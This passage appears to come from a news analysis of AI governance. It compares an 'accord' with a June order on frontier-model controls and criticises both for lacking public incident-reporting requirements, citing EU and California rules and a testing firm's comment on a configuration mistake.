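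The accord addresses this danger better than the June order because its controls apply during training as well as after release. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, while the order's classified test measures only cyber abilities. A model with dangerous biological abilities could therefore escape the NSA's designation if its hacking abilities were mediocre.

Neither measure requires companies to tell the public when something goes wrong. Axios found that the August framework has no standard for public incident reports. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. California requires reports to the state, but other companies can't learn from an accident that a competitor reports only to the government. Irregular, the testing company involved in the Meta incident, said the cause was the same kind of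 configuration mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.
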